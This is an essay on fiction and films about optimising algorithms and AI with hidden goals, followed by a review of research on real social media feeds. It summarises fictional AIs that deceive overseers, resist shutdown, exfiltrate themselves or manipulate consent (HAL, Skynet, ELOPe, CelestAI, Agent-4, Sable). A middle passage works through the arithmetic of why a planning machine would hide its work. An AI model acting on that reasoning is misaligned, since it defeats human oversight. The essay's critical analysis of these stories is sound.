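controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^b

where *b* is the smaller of the two counts divided by the larger. A post with 100 votes each way scores 200. With 150 one way and 50 the other it scores about 5.8, and with 190 and 10 about 1.3, although all three posts have 200 votes. The formula rewards posts that many people vote on and that split them evenly. It ignores whether a post is true or important, and a network trained to produce high scores would have no reason to care about either.

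A programmer called Shiri runs the network on an archive of 1.7 billion Reddit comments, and it produces inflammatory scenarios about American politics. The company then tries it on its own staff. Shiri shows the narrator a proposal about the design of their software. He finds it so obviously terrible that he thinks she has misunderstood the English words "true" and "false", while she finds it obviously right and close to what they were already doing. Two senior programmers next door split in the same way, and within minutes all four are fighting. Such a statement looks trivial on a list and causes harm only when people discuss it.

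Alexander tells the story from one side and never reveals what the proposal was, so readers can't judge who was right. The narrator sounds reasonable, as Shiri presumably would if she were telling the story. A passage that a MetaFilter user posted in *Sort By Controversial* (2019) considers the obvious defence of firmly resolving not to fight over statements like these. But people who have met one feel that they have discovered something unforgivable about their opponents, not that they have been manipulated. Later in the story, public controversies start to match items on the program's list.

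Boing Boing called the story a "wonderful metaphor for the engagement-maximized political climate". The metaphor fits only partly, because Alexander's program writes its statements, whereas a ranking algorithm chooses among posts that people have written. The story also gave readers the term "scissors statement", which *scissors statements*, an entry on the reasoning and AI forum LessWrong, defines as a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreement. Readers have tried to write them. In *real life sort by controversial*, one reader describes spending an hour on a single statement without making it much sharper, though one person's attempt is weak evidence about whether a machine could do better.

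### An app that serves its users

In Naomi Kritzer's *Better Living Through Algorithms* (2023), which won a Hugo Award, the company in the background is not behind the app. Linnea's boss, Keith, presses his staff to install Abelique, which he calls a wellness app. When she enters goals about productivity, the form wipes her answers and prompts her to start again for her own benefit. It also offers to generate a report for Keith that will make her look like "an obedient little worker bee". She admits she used to want to learn to draw.

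Abelique then takes over her small decisions. Volunteers wake her by telephone, and the app gives her a weekly menu, a bus route and a drawing exercise. When she opens Twitter, a message sends her to a forum for artists. Later she makes some of the wake-up calls herself. Users who keep their commitments sometimes receive money. The app also pays the bills of several people who have lost or left their jobs, until they find new ones. Rumours about who runs it range from the Chinese government to a mattress company.

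The app's payment system matters as much as its advice, because its income doesn't depend on how long users look at a screen. After a free month, the app rounds each purchase up to the next dollar. It keeps small differences, such as five cents on $3.95, and puts large ones, such as 75 cents on $1.25, in the user's savings. Kritzer doesn't confirm the dividing line, but it seems from her examples to be half a dollar. If it is, and prices end in every number of cents equally often, the app earns about 12 cents per purchase, or about $7 a month from someone who buys 60 things. The app even reduces its own income by suggesting that users wear clothes they already own, since those who do will buy fewer new ones.

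Linnea's friend Margo, a journalist, eventually finds out that computer scientists at Temple University in Philadelphia are behind Abelique. They built an AI to make people happier, starting with existing research on sleep and time outdoors, then tracked which suggestions helped. A former graduate student insists that they only compared two good things to see which worked better. But Abelique's users didn't know they were in an experiment, and they gave a secret organisation videos of their wardrobes. Kritzer has Linnea remark that the newspaper series "kind of glossed over the ethics".

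Doris Sutherland observes in *How Naomi Kritzer's Science Fiction Strips Away Cyberspace*, published by Women Write About Comics, that "the big twist is the lack of a twist". No cult or advertiser is behind the app. Employers are the first to attack it. Managers who had recommended it begin warning their staff about privacy around the time word spreads that it encourages people to go home at five o'clock. Newspapers call its makers shadowy, and new registrations stop. Margo's articles bring in new users again, including people selling meal-replacement shakes and multi-level marketing schemes. One morning Linnea's wake-up call is a recorded advertisement, and she starts to ignore the app. Someone on the artists' forum had already warned her that every online community eventually comes to an end.

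The researchers never change Abelique's goal. The app gets worse because a large group of people who trust each other is valuable to anyone with something to sell. In Kritzer's explanation, such a service can therefore decline even if the people running it mean well, and a reader who wanted to protect it would need to think about spam and funding as well as its objective. Abelique is much easier to leave than the Every, and it asks less of Linnea as she uses it less. Months later, another user suggests that they paint together in a park. When Linnea asks whether the app prompted the invitation, the other user replies that she just misses doing art.

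### An engineer's excuses

In Tomás B.'s *The Company Man* (2025), a satirical story that appeared on LessWrong, a company harms its users deliberately, or at least knowingly. The narrator improves reinforcement learning algorithms for a short-video app in San Francisco. He believes that the app manipulates children from an age when they can't be said to have chosen it. He still enjoys his daily work because the feedback comes quickly and the metrics are "even sort of clear". Tomás B. never specifies the metrics, which fits the narrator's reluctance to think about what they represent.

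He copes by playing the part of an ironic corporate psychopath. On his way to work he passes people bent double by fentanyl, and he calls them zombies to control his sympathy. The story clearly compares the app to the drug. He says his colleagues are among the nicest and smartest people anyone could meet, but he considers them worse than himself because they don't even need an excuse.

Esther, the colleague the narrator loves, belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. She has worked on the video app for years without protest to earn a place where she can influence something more important, the company's secret project to build an AI that improves itself. She argues that someone sane has to be in the room. The narrator joined because his shares might be worth a few galaxies if the AI doesn't kill everybody, and the chief executive has had a revelation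 in Peru. These excuses are enough to keep all three working at the company.

When the new system seizes computers belonging to the video division, Esther has a chance to shut everything down. The chief executive forbids it, and she stops before pressing the key. She later explains that she was "so used to doing what I was told". The narrator thinks it was already too late, so her obedience may have made no difference. The machine's behaviour belongs with stories about hidden goals, but Esther learned to obey during her years on the video app.

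Esther also uses the term "scissor statement", which she explains as a kind of wedge issue. Her example is shrimp welfare, which takes up little of effective altruists' effort but much of their conversation. In Alexander's story, it took a machine to produce such disputes. By 2025, a character could apply the term to an ordinary argument within a movement, with only a sentence of explanation.

### Actors playing the algorithm

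Jeff Orlowski's film *The Social Dilemma* (2020), distributed by Netflix, mixes interviews with acted scenes. Most of the interviewees used to work in technology, including Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google. The acted scenes follow a teenager, Ben, and his family. His younger sister smashes the plastic box where their mother has locked the family's phones, and Ben accepts a challenge to give up his phone for a week.

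Vincent Kartheiser plays three versions of the algorithm, who stand at consoles in a control room around a life-size model of Ben. One is responsible for engagement, another for growth (bringing users back and getting them to invite friends), and the third for advertising. When Ben stays away, they choose news of a former girlfriend to bring him back. When he watches, they sell his attention to an advertiser. They lead him towards a political movement called the Extreme Center, and he is arrested at a demonstration.

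The three goals are a fair simplification of what a social media company wants. The control room is more misleading because it suggests that something inside the system understands Ben and plots against him, when a feed ranker can work without doing either.

Critics of the industry also object that this kind of portrayal repeats its sales pitch. Advertising companies tell their clients that they can predict and change what people do, and a film in which three operators steer a boy from his bedroom to a riot presents the same power as a threat. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel named this habit "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. He complained that critics often accept the boosters' extravagant picture of a technology and merely call it bad instead of good, which draws attention to imaginary powers and away from duller problems. The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow similarly argued in *How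 to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that Zuboff and others take the companies' boasts about persuasion too seriously, and that the companies' real power comes from monopoly. On his account, a dominant search engine can mislead people without controlling their minds because they have nowhere else to look.

The objection also applies to several of the novels. The Every's apps nearly always work, and TheShop's are supposed to work. The objection applies less to *Feed*, where FeedTech has power over Violet because it owns a device she needs.

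Orlowski has explained the acted scenes as a way of showing what happens on the other side of the screen, where no camera can go. That is a good reason to dramatise the process rather than rely on interviewees to describe it, but it doesn't settle how much power the figures in the control room should have. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and long-standing critic of social media, gives a better answer in his interview, where he describes the product as a "gradual, slight, imperceptible change" in people's behaviour and perception. A change can be slight for each person and still matter. If a platform with two billion users alters what one in a hundred of them does, it has affected 20 million people, although it could not control Ben.

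Companies also play down their influence when critics complain and play it up when selling to advertisers. Facebook replied to the film in October 2020, accusing it of burying the substance in sensationalism and comparing its own algorithms to those that recommend films on Netflix. Neither what companies tell critics nor what they tell advertisers is reliable evidence of how strong the effects are, so the effects have to be measured. Lanier's version of the claim could still be true if they turned out to be small, but the version in Kartheiser's control-room scenes could not.

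### What each work maximises

| Work | Quantity maximised | Who chose it | Where the blame falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, *Feed* | Expected sales to each customer | The corporations behind the feed | Those corporations, and customers like Titus who go along with them |
| Kling, *QualityLand* | Sales, using predictions of what each person wants | TheShop | Companies that won't admit an error |
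| Eggers, *The Circle* | Employees' participation and everyone's openness | The founders and managers | The founders' beliefs, and Mae's readiness to adopt them |
| Eggers, *The Every* | Scores for conduct, friendship and productivity | The company, with Delaney inventing some of the worst | The company, and a public that welcomes its products |
| Alexander, "Sort by Controversial" | Evenly split disagreement | A small company, for commercial reasons | The company's carelessness, and each side's certainty that it is right |
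| Kritzer, *Better Living Through Algorithms* | Users' happiness | University researchers | Spammers and marketers, with some unease about the secret experiment |
| Tomás B., *The Company Man* | Unspecified metrics for a short-video app | The company | Employees who understand the harm and stay, and the executives above them |
| Orlowski, *The Social Dilemma* | Engagement, growth and advertising income | Social media companies | The business model |

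## Stories about machines with hidden goals

The companies in *Feed* and *The Every* are fairly open about what they want. In some other stories, the characters find out too late what a machine is trying to do. People may have kept its goal secret, it may pursue a goal nobody intended, or it may hide a goal of its own. Several of the best-known plots combine these.

### Malice and secrecy

| Machine | What people asked it to do | What it does | Why they notice too late |
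|---|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000, in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Run a spaceship and keep the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts on duty | Reports a fault that doesn't exist, then kills all but one of the crew | They trust a computer with a perfect record, and it reads their lips when they discuss disconnecting it |
| Skynet, in the *Terminator* films (from 1984) | Control American nuclear weapons | Starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off | They have taken people out of the decisions, and it learns faster than they expect |
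| The Entity, in the *Mission: Impossible* films of 2023 and 2025 | Attack other countries' computer systems | Falsifies what people see and hear, then takes over nuclear arsenals | They depend on networks and recordings that it can alter |

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001*, officials order the computer HAL to hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts. The order conflicts with HAL's duty to report accurately, and the strain unbalances it. HAL then starts concealing things itself. Skynet, in the *Terminator* films, hides very little. Its operators never gave it the goal of survival, and they discover that it has this goal when they try to shut it down. The Entity, in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), deceives people throughout, imitating voices and making a nonexistent enemy submarine appear on a sonar screen. American intelligence staff use typewriters to copy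 their files onto paper, which the Entity can't edit.

Nobody built these machines to harm their owners. Each acquires a will of its own, and the filmmakers explain little about how. Skynet's robots then hunt the survivors for decades, which audiences can easily take for hatred.

### Danger without malice

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, think a machine could be just as dangerous without hating anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, wrote in 2008 that an AI may neither love nor hate people but can still use their atoms for something else. In 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking compared such a machine to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who bears ants no ill will but floods an anthill that is in the way.

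The argument is that some things help with almost any task. A machine that is switched off can't finish its work, so a machine able to plan has a reason to prevent that. More computers and more money usually help too. Secrecy can help for the same reason. Suppose people who learned what a machine was doing would stop it seven times out of ten. Working openly, it would have a 30% chance of finishing. If it hid its work and people found out only one time in ten, its chance would rise to 93%. A machine that can plan and predict how people would respond if they knew could therefore have a reason to deceive them, even if it had no wish to deceive for its own sake.

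Novelists used the idea long before alignment research existed. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm take away every activity in which someone might get hurt, and use medicine to make people content with what is left. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), a defence computer given the task of preventing war does so by ruling the world and killing those who resist.

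People tend to overestimate the likelihood of futures that would make an entertaining film, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the good-story bias. A long war between humans and robots makes a good plot, but a machine far more capable than its opponents would probably win quickly.

### A tool that defends its own project

William Hertling's novel *Avogadro Corp* (2011) grew out of an argument over lunch. In *the lost kickstarter campaign*, Hertling (2014) recalled telling a friend that faster computers made human-level AI inevitable. The friend replied that programmers weren't clever enough to create it and challenged him to describe how it could happen. Hertling, a programmer, worked out a scenario from techniques he knew. Mal Warwick on Books' *cautionary tale about artificial intelligence* recommends the novel as an insider's warning.

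Avogadro is an internet company that is funded by advertising and runs a popular email service. David Ryan leads its Email Language Optimization Project, ELOPe, which suggests wording to make a message more persuasive. It tailors its suggestions to the recipient by analysing how that person has responded to others. According to Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2014), in a trial it persuaded even project team members who knew that the text had been enhanced. ELOPe also needs thousands of times more servers than any other project, which David has hidden from the company's leaders. When an executive threatens to remove ELOPe from the servers within two weeks, David changes the software. It will now scan the company's email and, to make the project succeed, secretly rewrite any message that mentions ELOPe.

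ELOPe's later behaviour follows from David's instruction to maximise success, which did not mention honesty. Suppose ELOPe considers two versions of an email about the project's budget. The honest version would give it a 10% chance of surviving and the misleading one 60%, so it sends the misleading one. A feed ranker compares posts in the same way.

The immediate threat to the project is a shortage of servers, so the first altered emails obtain 5,000 of them from other divisions. Experts in high-performance computing arrive to improve the code. With more capacity, ELOPe can analyse more messages and persuade more people, which brings in further resources. Employees who look closely at the project now threaten it, and they are locked out of their accounts or sent on pointless errands. Mike Williams, the chief architect, knows the software well enough to be a danger to it, and he is away on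 a pointless trip to Wisconsin when David needs him. Someone orders upgrades to the company's offshore data centres for no obvious reason, although they would benefit a system trying to stay running.

People fail to notice because each email looks ordinary, and anyone who suspects a message would normally check by sending another. Gene Keyes, an elderly auditor who distrusts computers, works from paper print-outs. Alone in the building during the two-week holiday shutdown, he finds a series of financial discrepancies that fit the same pattern.

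The story contains all three kinds of hidden goal. David conceals how much the project costs, nobody intends ELOPe to take over the company, and ELOPe conceals what it is doing. ELOPe's secrecy starts as a human choice, since David designed the edits to be silent. The plot doesn't depend on whether ELOPe is conscious. Fourmilab leaves that question open and compares ELOPe with Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and that almost everyone would agree is not conscious.

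The story's weak point is ELOPe's ability to plan. David's instruction explains why ELOPe prefers one action to another, but not how a tool for choosing words came to consider sending a man to Wisconsin. Hertling also complicates the moral by having Mike notice from news reports that ELOPe seems to be fostering peace agreements and calming financial markets. He ends his synopsis by asking whether the humans should even try to win.

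### Values, friendship and ponies

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is fan fiction based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. The toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and Hanna, an AI expert who runs the games studio, builds an AI called CelestAI to manage it. CelestAI's only drive is to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". Hanna has reason to be careful, because an AI she made for an earlier game showed signs of wanting to take over the world and her team had to shut it down. The fan wiki TV Tropes describes the plot in detail.

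In *Friendship Is Optimal*, an AI called CelestAI tells everyone its goal, which is to satisfy human values through friendship and ponies, but hides what that goal implies. Even its creator, Hanna, doesn't see all the implications. Satisfying values is Hanna's attempt at a safe objective, while the ponies are there because they are Hasbro's product. CelestAI can therefore satisfy people only inside the game, and anything that keeps them there serves its purpose. It steers players with points and badges, which do nothing except appeal to people's liking for rising numbers. Eventually it invents a way to copy human minds into the game permanently, which destroys the body. CelestAI ends up with all of its users' time, an extreme version of what a social media company seeks.

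Hanna did impose limits, but they specify what CelestAI must obtain and leave it free to choose how. It needs a person's consent before uploading them and mustn't coerce anyone, but she defined both terms loosely. Consent need not be informed, and saying the right words is enough. CelestAI gets Lars, a businessman from the games project, drunk before asking for his. It also needs permission to alter an uploaded person's mind. Lars spends an unhappy first month as a pony before he asks it to make him enjoy the life. He then complains that it should have arranged for him to want the change sooner, and realises from its silence that it had used the miserable month to make him want it.

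People can in principle refuse to upload, and one man does so until he dies. But those who leave include people who do essential, unsatisfying jobs, so life outside gets worse and more people follow. CelestAI also deletes copies of Hanna's research from the internet and persuades programmers who might build a rival to upload. This protects humanity from worse machines and CelestAI from competition. After the last human dies, CelestAI takes the Earth apart to build computers and moves on to other planets. Beings elsewhere survive only if they fit Hanna's definition of "human".

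Iceman wrote the story partly to draw attention to AI safety, but TV Tropes records that some readers needed to be told it was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. *Varieties of doom*, an essay on the ways AI could go wrong, calls the novella quasi-utopian. It discusses the risk that humans living beside a superior intelligence might feel useless and alone, which CelestAI solves by generating a circle of friends for each person. That reading is reasonable, because most of the characters do end up happy, which also makes it hard for the story to frighten readers.

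### A mind that needs admirers

Max Harms's *Crystal Society* (2016) is narrated by one of several minds inside a robot called Socrates, which runs on a crystal computer that seems too advanced for humans to have made. Each mind has a separate goal, but the scientists who study the robot think it has only one mind. A Very Literary Wiki explains that the minds must cooperate and pretend to be one to avoid deletion. The narrator's goal is to understand all humans and gain their adoration, according to the description that accompanies shurain's *Review of 'Crystal Society'*.

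Here the machine hides its separate minds because the scientists might delete some of them if they knew, the same motive as in the arithmetic about secrecy above. The narrator's own goal adds another reason, because people rarely adore someone they know is seeking adoration. An esteem-seeker will be helpful and charming when that wins esteem, and will lie when lying works better. From the outside, the scientists can't tell a robot that cares about them from one that needs their approval.

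The narrator resembles an influencer more than a platform, because it wants people to like it, not just to spend time with it. It also closely resembles current chatbots, which developers train partly on human ratings that reward answers people approve of. Harms published the novel years before such chatbots were popular.

First-person narration lets readers know the goal from the beginning and watch the scientists misread it, which the films and *Avogadro Corp* largely don't allow. The drawback is that a narrator must be intelligible to hold a reader for more than 500 pages, and an intelligible narrator sounds like a person. Harms complained in a later essay that even modern stories mostly show an AI that behaves "basically like a weird human", though his own narrator wants to be loved, a very human desire.

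### A search engine that means well

Before "Better Living Through Algorithms", Naomi Kritzer wrote about a kind machine in "Cat Pictures Please" (2015). A search engine becomes conscious without its makers noticing. It was built for a narrower purpose, but Steffen points out in *Hugo Short Story Review* that it takes an AI to find what people need, not just what they search for. The search engine knows where its users live, what they buy and what they would never tell anyone. According to Writing Atlas' *Cat Pictures Please*, it decides to use this knowledge for good, consults several religions' moral codes, and starts with the users who post the best cat photos.

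The engine in Kritzer's story uses the methods of an advertising company. It changes which results, listings and advertisements people see, and steers a depressed woman towards a therapist and a better job. She never learns that anyone is helping her. If the engine had wanted to sell her something, it would have used the same data and controls, and her experience would have been the same for some time. Unlike stories in which a machine's hidden goal is malicious, Kritzer's shows that a hidden goal can be good, although the people affected can't check that it is.

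The engine in Kritzer's story is also slightly unfair in its kindness, helping owners of photogenic cats before people in greater need because it likes cats. It models itself on the benevolent network in Bruce Sterling's story "Maneki Neko" (1998), which directs people to do one another favours. *the ai computer as therapist*, a critical article that compares the two, finds that Kritzer's machine comes close to being a person, while Sterling's humans behave less like people with minds of their own. Readers like Kritzer's machine partly because it resembles a person, and a likeable narrator makes it easy to overlook how much power it has.

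### Scenarios written as forecasts

Hanna writes a goal and CelestAI follows it literally, like a genie granting a badly worded wish. Eleven years later, in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman rejected this picture of AI. He argued that no existing AI worked like CelestAI, that neither GPT nor the Go-playing program AlphaGo had a utility function (a fixed score for outcomes that the whole system acts to maximise), and that none of these systems were agents. The last claim is now dated, because developers have since built systems that carry out long tasks on their own, but they still train those systems rather than write a goal into them.

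Harms sees this as a reason to worry more. He told his interviewer, Wilbin, that choosing the right goal is an unsolved problem and that machine learning makes matters much worse, because developers can understand very little of what drives the machine. On this view, readers would be wrong to conclude from CelestAI that Hanna should have worded her sentence better. Two works from 2025 tell stories in which the goal comes from training.

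*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, is a month-by-month narrative about the fictional company OpenBrain. Alexander, who wrote the short story "Sort by Controversial", helped turn the group's forecasts into readable prose. OpenBrain trains AI systems to do AI research, and each generation helps build the next. One system, Agent-4, is meant to speed up research while obeying a written set of principles. Training rewards success at research far more reliably than it instils the principles, and Agent-4 comes to treat them as obstacles and starts planning to align its successor with itself.

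Unlike the characters in most of the novels, OpenBrain's staff notice the warning signs. An older system that monitors Agent-4 turns up evidence against it, and a whistleblower goes to the press. But the evidence falls short of proof, and a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company continues despite the warning, and machines that pursue Agent-4's goals eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down, builds systems whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control, although a small committee holds enormous power.

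Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in the middle of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains a system named Sable to solve hard problems. Sable reasons mostly in a form that people can't read, and recognises that further training would change its goals. It smuggles a copy of itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a disease that makes humanity dependent on AI for treatment. Galvanic's tests miss all this because they look only for the kinds of misbehaviour the company expects.

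Both works make a company central. The machines hide their aims, but competing firms decide to build them and to keep using them.

### What detail adds to an argument

Hertling's lunchtime challenge shows how a scenario should be used. His friend thought something was impossible, and one coherent story is a fair answer to that. Writing the story also forces an author to be specific. To show an AI taking over a company, the author must decide where the servers come from, who would notice the bill and why that person does nothing. Readers can then dispute each step, which is harder with a general warning. Stories also hold people's attention. Harms has met many people without a technical background who finished *AI 2027* and would never have read a technical paper half as long.

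A story can't show how likely its events are, and detail makes that mistake easier. The probability that two things both happen can't be greater than the probability that one of them does:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a broader event that includes it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described asking professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. One group gave an average estimate of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations, and their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the second event is a special case of the first. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which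 made it easier to imagine.

Harms thinks well-written fiction triggers this bias even when readers know it is fiction. He counts President Biden's reported alarm at *Mission: Impossible* among the cases of fiction influencing a leader. In an embarrassing example of his own, he confidently told someone at a party that the Disney corporation doesn't own Disney World, which he had read in a science-fiction novel and remembered as a surprising fact.

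A long story can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11%. Readers who found every step plausible may think the whole story is too. But extinction could still be likely if many such stories led to it. If five stories, each with that 11% chance and no two of which could both happen, all ended in human extinction, the chance of extinction would be about 54%. Showing that Sable's disease is far-fetched therefore does little to refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who present it as one invented route. They compare their claim to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water without predicting the path of each molecule. They still need an argument, separate from the story of Sable, that most routes lead to extinction.

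*AI 2027* has a subtler version of the problem. Its two endings remind readers that the future is uncertain, but the plot is the same until they split, which hides the uncertainty in the earlier steps. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year when they published, but their median estimates were somewhat later, and readers may remember 2027 as a firm prediction. Lunt's *I Read Red Heart and I Heart It* simply lists the work among fictional doomsday scenarios.

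Fiction can also assume an answer to a disputed question. Evidence is needed to determine whether current language models seek power or only imitate characters who do, but Harms notes that a novelist can assume an answer and explore what follows. He considers this freedom both useful and dangerous, and recommends that writers draw attention to whatever they are unsure of and let readers think about it before the plot gives an answer.

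### Is the runaway optimiser a company?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a different explanation of these stories in a BuzzFeed News essay of December 2017. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries that improves itself until it covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this behavior was strange for an intelligent being but familiar from companies. The machine grows exponentially, destroys its rivals and ignores any harm it does to others. He wrote that when technology executives tried to imagine superintelligence, they came up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

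In Chiang's account, the strawberry machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its goal still makes sense. People who work for companies have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. Esther in *The Company Man* fits this description, since she knows that the video app harms children and keeps building it. Chiang concluded that executives worry about imaginary machines because they enjoy it more than thinking about regulation of their own firms.

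In *Orga is not Mecha*, the literary scholar Heffernan (2023) treats fear of rogue machines as an unconscious way of avoiding responsibility for the social and environmental damage the AI industry does. She traces the fear to literal readings of fiction. Alan Turing, for example, cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) when he predicted in 1951 that machines would take control. Butler's characters destroy 271 years' worth of inventions, but he explained that he was mocking a "specious misuse of analogy".

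A fear can be justified whatever its origin, however, and Heffernan's history doesn't fit Chiang's explanation well. Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s, were mathematicians with no firms to defend. The resemblance between companies and runaway machines also counts against Chiang's conclusion. If even companies made up of people keep pursuing a measurable goal after it becomes harmful, that is evidence that such goals are dangerous, and a machine would have fewer restraints. A company depends on staff who can object, resign or leak documents, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook. It also moves at human speed, and courts can break it up.

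*Avogadro Corp* fits Chiang's reading up to the night David changes the code. Avogadro makes its money from persuasion, David hides his costs to protect a project he has staked his career on, and ELOPe first wins him a bigger budget. Any large organisation has managers who would do the same with a less capable tool. Heffernan's complaint that such stories shift blame onto machines is weak here because Hertling shows who gave the instruction and why.

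After that night the novel supports the reply to Chiang. ELOPe acts against the company's interests, taking servers from divisions that earn money and disabling the people who protect the company. Avogadro had ordinary restraints that were working, including an executive prepared to cut off a wasteful project. A dishonest manager could have lied to that executive, but he couldn't have rewritten every email that might have exposed him, and he could have changed his mind. David does change his mind, and the software goes on without him. Gene's paper records would have been useful against either a dishonest manager or ELOPe. ELOPe got its goal and its access to everyone's mail from the corporation, but nobody can stop it because it is software rather than a manager.

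## How fictional feeds compare with real recommender systems

Researchers have used real products to test several factual claims found in stories about feeds and persuasive software. Five claims recur in these stories: feeds show people things they wouldn't choose on reflection, feeds change what people believe, the software learns to manipulate its users, one algorithm controls what everyone sees, and the company knows about the harm.

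Much of the evidence concerns Twitter, now X, because researchers could collect its feeds through a browser extension without the company's help. That method requires programming, money and willing users. Researchers can also work with a platform or collect data through its official interface, but *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that companies increasingly restrict both.

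### Feeds and considered choices

Fictional recommender systems often give users things they never wanted, as when Peter Jobless receives a pink vibrator in *QualityLand*. Click records can't show whether real feeds do this, so researchers also have to ask users.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes an audit that Smitha Milli and colleagues ran in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for them and covered the page so that they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, what emotions its author expressed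 and how it made them feel.

Comparing the ranked tweets with the newest ones accounts for whom people choose to follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will get an angry feed either way. The researchers measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers vary among the chronological tweets. If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones, and a difference of 0.06 would put it ahead of only about 52%.

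| What participants judged | Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Their own view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The fictional claim holds for the political tweets, which users valued less when the ranking algorithm chose them. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the ranked ones. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, so the system that kept them there longer also showed them political tweets they valued less.

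Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by what the person said they wanted to see. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed based on people's stated preferences may therefore still be one-sided, though a platform choosing from more than twenty tweets could probably find civil posts from opponents that users would be happy to read. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the researchers recorded each timeline at a single moment.

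Economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied the same question in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Those who could limit their own future screen time used their phones less, and the economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of the time people spent on social media. That is a large share, but most of that time had other causes. The users of OwnSelf in *The Every* have lost much more control than the average person in the experiment.

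### Feeds and beliefs

Experiments on real recommender systems have tested for much smaller changes in users than the one that leads to Ben's arrest in *The Social Dilemma*, and the largest found almost no change.

During the 2020 presidential election, Meta let independent academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram users. Garcia (2023) called the collaboration remarkable in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) describes a three-month experiment with more than 20,000 consenting participants on each platform, in which users were moved from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Users moved to the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources,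 though those on Facebook saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes, including their feelings about the other party, hardly changed. Companion experiments cut reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources, and those changes didn't affect attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change on X and did find an effect. The figures here come from the preprint, and *Science* published the final version in 2025. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model scored the political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about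 11% of what participants normally saw.

In one experiment the extension pushed about 85 hostile posts a day far down the average user's feed. In a parallel experiment it inserted about 11 extra ones a day. The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with changes to the feed only in the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. Afterwards they rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The true effects could therefore be close to zero or about twice the estimates.

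Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. But they surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts or keeps growing. In surveys inside the feed, people also reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, but that difference was no longer significant by the final survey.

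Two differences likely help explain why Guess and colleagues found so little change and Piccardi and colleagues found some. First, a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of them may cancel out. Facebook users who switched to one saw less incivility but more politics and more unreliable news, while the extension on X moved only the posts most likely to make people dislike their opponents. Second, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily altered its ranking around the 2020 election to hold back unreliable news, so the ranked feed used for comparison may have contained less unreliable news than usual.

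A third possibility is that a feed has much of its effect early. Everyone in the Meta experiments had already used a ranked feed, perhaps for years, and switching it off may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and in 2023 the researchers randomly assigned active American users to one or the other for seven weeks. There were 4,965 participants, according to Nature Asia.

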